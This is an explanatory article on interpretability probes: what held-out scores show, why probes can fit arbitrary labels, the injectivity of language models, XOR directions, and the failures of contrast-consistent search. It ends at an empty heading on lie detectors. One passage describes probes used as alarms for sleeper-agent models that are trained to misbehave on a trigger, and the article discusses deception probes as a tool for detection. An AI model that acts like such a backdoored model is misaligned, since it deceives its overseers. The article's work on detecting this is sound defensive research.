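# Can interpretability probes be made to read arbitrary content, and what makes a readout valid?

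## What a probe is and what its score can show

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the internal activity of a neural network, while the network stays fixed. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at some point in its computation, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is true. Probing is among the most common methods in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks. The method is disputed because the probe is also a trained model, so a good score may be due as much to the probe as to the network.

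### The recipe

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. In current models an activation has thousands of coordinates, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain recordings in the early 2000s (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*). The linear probe for artificial networks goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*). They attached a simple classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, and compared these classifiers to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. Around the same time, several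 groups working on language began to train classifiers on word and sentence vectors.

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, feeds it a set of inputs with known labels and stores the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these pairs of activation and label, and scores it on the rest. Only this held-out score counts, because a probe can memorise the examples it trained on. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) adds that the score depends not only on the network but also on the network's training data, the probe and the probe's training data.

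For a property with two values, the standard linear probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate. The product w·h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts w·h + b into a probability p between 0 and 1. Since p exceeds one half exactly when w·h + b is positive, the probe divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to w.

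A probe with a hidden layer first computes many such weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function (for instance, one that replaces negative values with zero), and then applies the formula above to the results, so its boundary can bend. It also has far more adjustable numbers to fit to the data. On activations with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097, while one with 512 hidden units has about 2.1 million.

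### A probe for truth

A researcher runs 2,000 short statements through a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations. Half are true, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and half are false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The researcher stores a middle layer's activation at each statement's final full stop, trains a linear probe on 1,600 of these activations to classify the statements as true or false, and tests it on the other 400. If the probe labels 95% of the test statements correctly, what has the researcher learned about the model?

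The example simplifies a real experiment. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements of this kind in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. In the two larger models they tested, probes trained only on number comparisons reached over 95% accuracy on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, so what the probes had picked up was not specific to arithmetic.

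Early probing work in language had more modest targets, such as parts of speech and sentence structure. Neural translation systems had no explicit grammar built in, and researchers wanted to know how much of it they had learned anyway. Probing for truth could instead help show what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of eliciting a person's beliefs, such as offering bets, fail on a language model, whereas its internal state can be inspected. A reliable truth probe might reveal that a model is writing something its activations represent as false. Researchers have similar hopes for probes that detect deception, or that detect whether a model distinguishes a safety test from ordinary use.

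Some of these probes work very well as alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models deliberately made to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. They took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous and subtracted the average activation for the answer "no" from the average for "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC of over 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input ranked above a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained this by the large distance between the two groups of activations, which many directions would separate. The score may be good enough for an alarm, but it is weak evidence that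 the direction represents danger.

### Four claims of rising strength

According to Belinkov, papers have taken good probe scores to show the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information, often without defining the terms. These descriptions can cover at least four claims: that a property can be extracted from the activations, that it is easy to extract, that the network uses it, or that the network represents it in a sense that allows the network to represent it wrongly.

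Extraction is what the held-out score measures most directly. Information theory gives the claim an exact form. The mutual information between the label Z and the activation h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss (its cross-entropy) can never be lower, in expectation, than the remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a minimum for the mutual information. With half the statements true, H(Z) is one bit. If the truth probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. A failed probe, by contrast, shows very little, since a better one might have succeeded. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats the estimation of mutual information as the whole purpose of probing,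 and on that basis rejects the common advice always to prefer simple probes.

However, activations can contain information in a form that is hard to extract. Suppose that the linear truth probe had scored 50%, which is chance, and only the probe with a hidden layer had reached 95%. Truth would then be extractable but not easily so, and the larger probe might have computed much of the answer itself. If the same cities appeared in the training and test statements, the activations might contain only the names of the places, and the probe might have learned the cities' locations from the training statements. Neuroscientists encounter the same problem in vision. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder could extract it. Alain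 and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information in the picture but which nobody could decode quickly enough to escape the lion.

Linear probes became the default because they test whether information is easy to read, as well as present. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the last layer, even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the image itself. Later layers put that information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. How easy information is to read depends on the reader, just as an encrypted file is readable to someone who has the key. A linear probe stands in for the next layer of the network, but Ivanova and colleagues object that it does so imperfectly, because the vast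 majority of layer-to-layer steps in language models are nonlinear.

A property that a linear probe reads easily may play no part in what the network does. The truth signal above the full stop could be a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of a certain property, so the network had no reason to track it, yet probes could still learn to predict that property from the network's activations. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe on an early layer predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95, accounting for 95% of the variation. The researchers then shifted the activations along the probe's direction, so that the probe would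 read an extra fifth of the task as done. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not move towards those of a later stage. The researchers tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, so a different intervention might still have worked.

Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds therefore requires intervening on the network. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the network perform worse when the activation carries less information about the property but keeps its information about everything else. Marks and Tegmark ran a related test by pushing activations along their probes' truth directions. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter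 model, a direction trained on statements about cities with logistic regression, the standard method, scored 0.13. The difference between the average activations of true and false city statements scored 0.77. The two probes classified the test statements about equally accurately, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

Information that a network uses is not always easy to extract, if "easy" means that a linear probe can read it. The network may well use the information in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses.

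The remaining question is what the signal represents. If pushing the activation along the probe's direction flips the model's answer from "false" to "true", the network uses the signal, but the signal may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark raise the possibility that it could be how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" goes with "China", and for simple statements about cities, association and truth nearly coincide. They also derived a direction from nonfactual text by comparing passages with a likely last token to passages with an unlikely one. On the scale just described, this direction scored 0.70, almost as much as the direction from the city statements. Truth and probability were strongly correlated in the sentences used for this test, which probably explains the effect. It also means that the intervention could not distinguish which of the two the model was using.

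Harding requires that an activation be able to misrepresent a property in order to count as representing it. The proposed test is to take an input on which the network errs, change the activation so that it indicates the correct value, and check whether the output improves. Baker and colleagues explain why information alone cannot meet this standard. A brain area that responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces carries accurate information about the category "face or face-like socket". We can call its response to a socket a mistake only after deciding that the area's function is to detect faces. Similarly, if the truth probe's direction tracks what people commonly believe, a high score on a popular falsehood is not an error.

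Philosophers disagree about whether the criteria for representation should include the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models (2025)* leaves it out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their criteria are accuracy, use, coherence (a statement and its negation should receive opposite readings), and uniformity (the same decoding should work across subjects such as geography and arithmetic). The disagreement has limited importance for probing in practice, because all of these accounts require considerably more than a high held-out score.

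### Four ways for content to be arbitrary

A probe can score well on a property that the model doesn't represent. This matters because a great many wrong readings can fit a given set of activations, and they arise in four ways.

A probe with enough adjustable parameters can fit any labelling of the data, even a random one. Researchers measure how far it does this with control tasks, which have randomly assigned answers. A probe may also read a property that correlates with the one it is meant to read. For example, the labels "true", "commonly believed" and "easy to verify" coincide on almost every statement uncontroversial enough to go into a dataset. The robot probe gave nearly the same reading when the instruction named a different fruit, which suggests that it was reading the scene rather than the task. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without any labels,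 do not remove this ambiguity, because someone still has to choose a name for each direction.

More ambitious methods match a network to any algorithm a researcher chooses. They pair parts of the activations with the algorithm's variables and test the pairing through interchange interventions, which replace part of the activation for one input with the same part from another. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that even a network with random weights can appear to implement the chosen algorithm if the pairing is allowed to be complex enough. Verbalisers, which are language models that receive another model's activation and describe its content in words, can output any sentence. They can produce a fluent and plausible description by reconstructing the original input and guessing from there. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies have found this failure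 to be severe and common.

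## Why a probe can be fitted to almost any labels

The truth probe has 4,097 parameters but is trained on only 1,600 statements. With more parameters than examples, it can usually fit any assignment of "true" and "false" to those statements, even one made by coin toss. A probe trained on coin-toss labels will fail on new statements, but a probe trained on labels that follow an arbitrary rule about the text can still pass, because the activations contain information about the text.

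### Counting the labellings

There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels. A linear classifier can reproduce a labelling if some flat boundary has all the points with one label on one side and all the rest on the other. In d dimensions, for boundaries through the origin, the number of such labellings is

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that in any group of d or fewer points, none is a weighted sum of the others. It bears the name of the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, but it is older. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier authors and traces their proofs back to the geometer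 Ludwig Schläfli.

A probe's constant counts as one more dimension. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in the neural network textbook *Neural Smithing* that appending the number 1 to every activation turns the constant into an extra weight, so the boundary passes through the origin again. A probe with a constant therefore fits C(N, d+1) labellings.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds the points one at a time. Each step starts with a labelling of N points that some boundary separates, and adds a new point. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new one, shifting the boundary slightly puts the new point on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise only one label is possible. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) labellings allow both labels.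 This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying it repeatedly down to a single point, which has two labellings, yields the formula.

The four corners of a square are a small example. They lie in a plane and the classifier has a constant, so d is 3. A line can produce all eight labellings of the first three corners. For six of the eight, the line can also pass through the fourth corner, so shifting it slightly gives that corner either label. For the other two, the fourth corner can have only one label. The total is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 labellings, as the formula gives: 2 × (1 + 3 + 3). The remaining two of the sixteen possible labellings give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones. If each corner stands for a combination of two yes-or-no properties, these two labellings are XOR ("exclusive or", true when exactly one of the properties holds) and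 its opposite.

For 1,000 statements and a probe on 4,096 coordinates, the sum in the formula includes every non-zero binomial coefficient and equals 2^999. Doubling it gives 2^1,000, the number of possible labellings, so the probe can fit all of them. Linear algebra gives the same result directly. If the 1,000 activations are linearly independent, the equations w·h = +1 for statements marked "true" and w·h = −1 for those marked "false" have a solution for any labelling, with 3,096 dimensions of freedom. If a researcher marked every statement about Canada as false, a probe could still fit the training data perfectly.

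The dataset has to be much larger before a linear probe starts failing to fit random labels. The probe has an even chance of fitting a random labelling when there are twice as many points as adjustable numbers, which here means 8,194 points. In high dimensions, the chance drops sharply around that size. By the formula, a linear probe can fit about 98% of labellings of 8,000 statements and about 1% of labellings of 8,400.

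Real activations need not be in general position, and the count is then lower. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that the assumption usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures, and prove that the number of separable labellings then lies between C(N, s) and C(N, r). Here r is the number of independent directions the points span, and s is the largest number such that any s of the points are independent. Suppose 1,000 statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" had activations spanning only 300 directions. The probe could then fit almost none of their 2^1,000 labellings. Activations that lie near such a space, but not exactly in it, can still be independent. A probe could then fit any labels to them, but it would need very large weights to use the small differences.

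### What new statements rule out

A probe trained on coin-toss labels fails on held-out data because the label of a new statement has no connection to its activation or to any training label. Whatever the probe learned, it should get about 200 of the 400 test statements right, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 380 would be about 18 standard deviations above that.

It is harder to explain why a probe with so much freedom would do well on new statements. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training labels can put it on either side. With 1,600 training statements in general position and 4,097 adjustable numbers, every new statement is ambiguous, so fitting the training labels does not determine how a probe will classify it. Even with four training examples per adjustable number, about a third of new points would be ambiguous if the labels were chosen at random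 from the separable labelings.

Cover deliberately left out two facts that help probes work in practice. Points of the same category tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. A good held-out score therefore shows that the labels follow the layout of the activations in a way that the training method can pick up. That layout reflects many things about the text, most of which the network may not use.

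Suppose a researcher labels each statement by whether it has an even number of letters, or by whether the city's name starts with a letter from A to M. These labels are arbitrary but not random, since the same rule produces the training and test labels. A probe that recovers enough of the text from the activation and learns the rule will label new statements correctly. A probe with a single hidden layer can in principle approximate any such rule, though it may need an enormous number of hidden units. Whether it learns the rule in practice depends on its size, the amount of training data and the difficulty of the rule. Control tasks measure how well a given probe can learn arbitrary labels, for example by assigning each word type a random label.

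### Why every layer contains the answer

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this worry into a theorem. Let s be the input sentence, h the activations that the network computes from it and Z the label. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that no computation on s can add information about Z:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; s)

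Suppose also that the network is injective, so that different sentences always produce different activations. Then some function g recovers the sentence from the activations, s = g(h), and the inequality applies in the other direction as well:

I(Z; s) = I(Z; g(h)) ≤ I(Z; h)

The two quantities must be equal. An injective layer contains exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does.

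For the truth probe, this means that the researcher could have known the first claim in the previous section, that truth can be extracted, without training a probe. Given how the world is, the words of a statement determine whether it is true, so the sentence carries one full bit about the label. An injective layer preserves that bit. The same holds for the parity of the letter count, and for a network with random weights, which has learned no geography. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about the network.

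The researchers' own measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector. By the theorem, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because a BERT vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Yet in Turkish, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the best probe on fastText left only 0.23. BERT's worse result must come from the probes and the limited training data, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best.

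Such experiments therefore measure how easily a particular kind of probe can learn a property from a particular amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is reasonable to study and recommend that researchers define ease properly. They warn that the number of layers in the probe is too crude a measure.

### Whether language models are injective

The theorem depends on the assumption that no two sentences share an activation. Pimentel and colleagues argued that this was plausible because there are only countably many sentences, while the space of vectors is continuous, so two sentences would be extremely unlikely to share a vector exactly. But parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, do produce the same output for different inputs. Normalisation, for instance, discards the overall scale of a vector. It was therefore conceivable that whole networks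 gave different sentences the same activation too.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation in a transformer that reads text from left to right. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a function of the network's weights. This function is analytic (smooth and described by a power series around every point) because the usual components of a transformer are analytic. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two activations differ, so the activations are equal only on a set of weights with no volume.

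Random starting weights have probability zero of landing in a set without volume, and the researchers showed that training doesn't change this. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume onto a set without any. So after any finite number of steps, different prompts still have different activations, with probability one.

Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through six language models and compared about 5 billion pairs of activations. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again finding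 no collisions.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation with 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber these values, so some prompts must share an activation. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the limit doesn't matter in practice for short statements about cities. Even rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no shared activations in the tests.

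The larger limitation is that injectivity guarantees only that different inputs produce different activations, however small or tangled the difference. Recovering the property may take a very large probe or an unrealistic amount of data. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore uses a practical standard, treating a model as invertible if someone can actually find a function that recovers the input. Nikolaou and colleagues did recover exact prompts, though their method needs the activations at every position.

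They also argue that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because a probe cannot fail for lack of information. This is right, at least for properties that the text determines. But the theorem also weakens what a successful probe shows. It applies to freshly initialised networks as much as to trained ones, so the presence of the information is not evidence of learning.

### Linear probes that read XORs

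Linear probes look safer because they can read only what a weighted sum of a layer's activations can capture. If a layer encoded two properties along two directions and computed nothing else from them, a linear probe could not read their XOR, just as no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The layer would need a third direction that depends on the combination of the two properties, and researchers had little reason to expect one for unrelated properties.

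Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models might often have directions for XORs of arbitrary features. Sam Marks set out to refute this in a 2024 blog post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, but the results supported it. The experiment reused true and false statements about cities, along with negated versions such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on activations at the final full stop, taken from a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. One target was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'", which is true when exactly one of the two holds and has no apparent use to the model. In every case Marks tried, some linear probe classified the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly on held-out statements.

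A first explanation is that a wide network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some direction matches the XOR by chance. To test this, Marks shuffled the model's weights and trained the probes again. The new probes could still read the name and the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. A probe for plain "or" would reach that accuracy without any XOR direction, since "or" and XOR agree in three of the four combinations. This result is evidence against pure chance, although a commenter found that random networks could make XORs readable when the input contained many redundant copies of each property.

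Other explanations rely on what the trained model computes. It may track many features that each correlate slightly with a combination of the two properties, and the probe may add these features together. Marks considered this the most likely account but was not satisfied with it. Commenters proposed that the two properties interfere with each other. If the same attention heads (the components that move information between positions) carry both, the model will represent one property slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Others suggested that early layers compute many combinations in advance because later layers might use them. Combining everything with "not" might also be useful to a model, since negation reverses so much of a sentence's meaning.

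Readers also noticed that some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which should not happen when the training and test examples are independent. The cause was the small, balanced dataset, with about 1,500 statements in each half. Suppose it contains ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the random split puts four true ones and two false ones in the training set, the test set gets one true and three false. A probe that learned "India means true" will then do worse than chance. This dependence makes weak baselines look weaker than they are, so it affects the comparison with the shuffled network more than the near-perfect scores on the trained one. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs of a different kind, mainly to check that the problem did not recur with more data.

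The effect is not universal. With a different model and product reviews, another researcher could read the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, commenters exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

Where XORs are readable, they can make the truth probe less reliable on negated statements. Suppose none of its training statements contains "not". On those statements, truth and the XOR of truth and negation have identical labels, so the probe learns a mixture of both directions. Let truth move the activation by a along its direction, and let the XOR move it by b along a perpendicular one. If the probe's weights are proportional to these amounts, the two contributions add up to a² + b² on the training statements. On negated statements, the XOR's contribution changes sign, so the total falls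 to a² − b². If a and b are equal, the total is zero and the probe cannot distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If b is half of a, the probe still classifies them correctly, but by a smaller margin.

The second case is closer to what Marks observed. The name and the negation were visible in the three directions along which the activations varied most, but their XOR was visible only from the sixth direction onwards. Truth probes trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but those trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones.

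### What a linear probe excludes

With enough data, a linear probe can fit only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. For 100,000 statements, a probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit at most about 2^24,700 of the 2^100,000 labellings. If a probe succeeds on a dataset of that size, the property fits the layer's geometry unusually well. The probe cannot have merely memorised its examples, or worked out a complicated rule from properties that the layer represents separately but does not combine.

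Which properties a linear probe can read depends on how the layer arranges them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for the idea that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces. One of its examples is a small transformer trained on move sequences from Othello games, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% at telling the discs of the player to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). A disc is black when it is "mine" or White is to move, but not both. Colour is therefore an XOR of ownership and turn, and this network apparently did not have a good direction for it.

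A linear probe can fit labels that are not linearly separable in the input, because the network may already have transformed the input nonlinearly. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) proved in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights will very probably transform two sets of points so that a flat boundary can separate them. A property can therefore become linearly readable even in an untrained network.

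Lee and colleagues recommend naming the model, the layer, the property and the dataset in any claim of linear representation. The dataset matters because a linear probe cannot distinguish two properties, such as truth and common belief, if every example in the dataset has the same label for both.

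## Probes that read a correlated property instead of the named one

Suppose some other property agrees with truth on 95% of the statements in the researcher's dataset. It could be common belief, or a style of phrasing in the source that supplied the true statements. A probe that read only this property, and read it perfectly, would label about 380 of the 400 test statements correctly, matching the truth probe's score. More statements from the same source would not help, because the two properties would still agree on 95% of them. A good held-out score shows that the probe's rule works on new examples from the same source, but a rule based on the correlated property would also work on them.

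The errors could reveal that the probe reads the other property, since each would be a statement on which the two properties differ. However, a researcher who had not thought of the other property would probably mistake these errors for noise. If the two properties agreed on every statement, the probe would make no errors to inspect.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, so it calls a cow on sand a camel. They expect truth to be harder to isolate than cows, because researchers can use only statements whose labels nobody disputes, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with "true and contains no negation", "true and written in the style of Wikipedia", "accepted by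 the scientific community" and many other properties. Researchers can add examples that break some of these correlations, but breaking all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

A probe can appear to detect a property that is absent from the activations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which a network's representation contained the feature for its main task but not the feature for a certain concept. When the concept and the task were uncorrelated in the data, a probe for the concept scored about 50%, as it should. The score rose as the correlation increased, although the concept was still missing from the representation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not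 causally necessary for it.

### Contrast-consistent search

A truth probe would be most useful for statements whose truth people do not know, but people cannot label those statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find truth without labels. CCS uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

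CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes the activation at the last token of each. One text is true and the other false, but they also end in different words. To keep the probe from reading the final word, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average over all questions of

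L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rewards confidence, since without it the probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

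The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss does not determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test set. A CCS probe therefore cannot score below 50%.

The CCS loss is defined without reference to truth, but Burns and colleagues hoped that few other features in a language model would satisfy both of its terms. Their first results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets. When wrongly answered questions preceded the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.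 Burns and colleagues caution that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

### Every feature of the questions satisfies the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the consistency and confidence terms do not single out truth. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is any function that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h, so a probe that only reports whether the number of letters is even achieves a loss of zero.

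A second theorem shows that even when a CCS probe is imperfect, every possible set of answers has a probe with exactly the same loss as the one that training found, under a corrected version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. The proof replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the trained probe disagrees with the chosen answers, which reverses the probe's answer. The sum p⁺ + p⁻ then differs from one by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the consistency term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same because the corrected loss is symmetric.

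The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but a linear probe may be unable to compute them, and training may not find them. The number of letters in the question is the same for both texts in a pair, so a direction that encodes only its parity would move p⁺ and p⁻ together, while the loss requires them to be opposite. A linear probe therefore needs a direction for the XOR of parity and final word. Marks found that language models often have directions for XORs of unrelated properties.

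### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked out the word. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the review's sentiment could still be read from the model's activations.

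*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how CCS can find a word that appears in both texts of a pair instead of the model's knowledge. If the model represents XORs, the difference between the "positive" and "negative" activations of a pair contains an extra vector v₁ when the prompt has "Banana" and v₂ when it has "Shed". Subtracting the averages over the whole dataset removes (v₁ + v₂)/2 from this difference, leaving (v₁ − v₂)/2 for "Banana" prompts and the opposite for "Shed" prompts. The probe can then satisfy both terms of the loss by reading which word is present.

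In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, after an introduction that called Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. But they may not have been reading an opinion, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that detected only whether the final word matched the word in Alice's sentence would behave the same way.

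A third version never stated Alice's opinion. The prompt asked for the topic of a text, and its examples showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct one. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this in three other models, where CCS remained accurate.

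Laurito and colleagues also proposed reducing the effect of distracting words by grouping the pairs by the average of each pair's two activations. The inserted word affects this average, but the answer and its truth cancel out. Subtracting averages within each group then removes the (v₁ − v₂)/2 left over from the word. In Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on the modified reviews from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for labelled logistic regression. They say the method does not help distinguish what a model knows from what it simulates a character knowing.

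Adding more rules of logic to the loss would probably not help with that either. A simulated character's beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own, and Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs because doing so helps predict what different people write. Levinstein and Herrmann make the argument formally. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is one. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the same consistency test as "true". The consistency term may contribute little anyway. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, taking the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most scored 70.1%, about one point less than CCS.

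### Negated statements and the replies

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained with and without labels on LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model. They first rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements about several topics. Accuracy was between 69% and 97% on a topic left out of training, but between 37% and 41% on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The first result looks like evidence for a general representation of truth, but a probe that largely ignored the word "not" would also score below chance on the negated facts. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

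In one study, CCS probes trained on pairs of statements and their negations reached almost zero loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. CCS subtracts each group's average activation, which should have prevented this. The subtraction may have failed because these probes had a hidden layer, which allows a curved boundary. A curved boundary can completely separate two groups of points with the same average, but a flat one can't.

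Later work found better transfer. Marks and Tegmark showed that probes generalise better when trained on statements together with their opposites, because features that merely accompany truth in one kind of statement no longer predict the label. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the main problem was the model rather than the probe. They trained simple probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on no topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Beating chance doesn't require high accuracy, so the results show that plain and negated truth have more in common in larger models, but not that probes read negated statements reliably.

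### Lie detectors that read obedience

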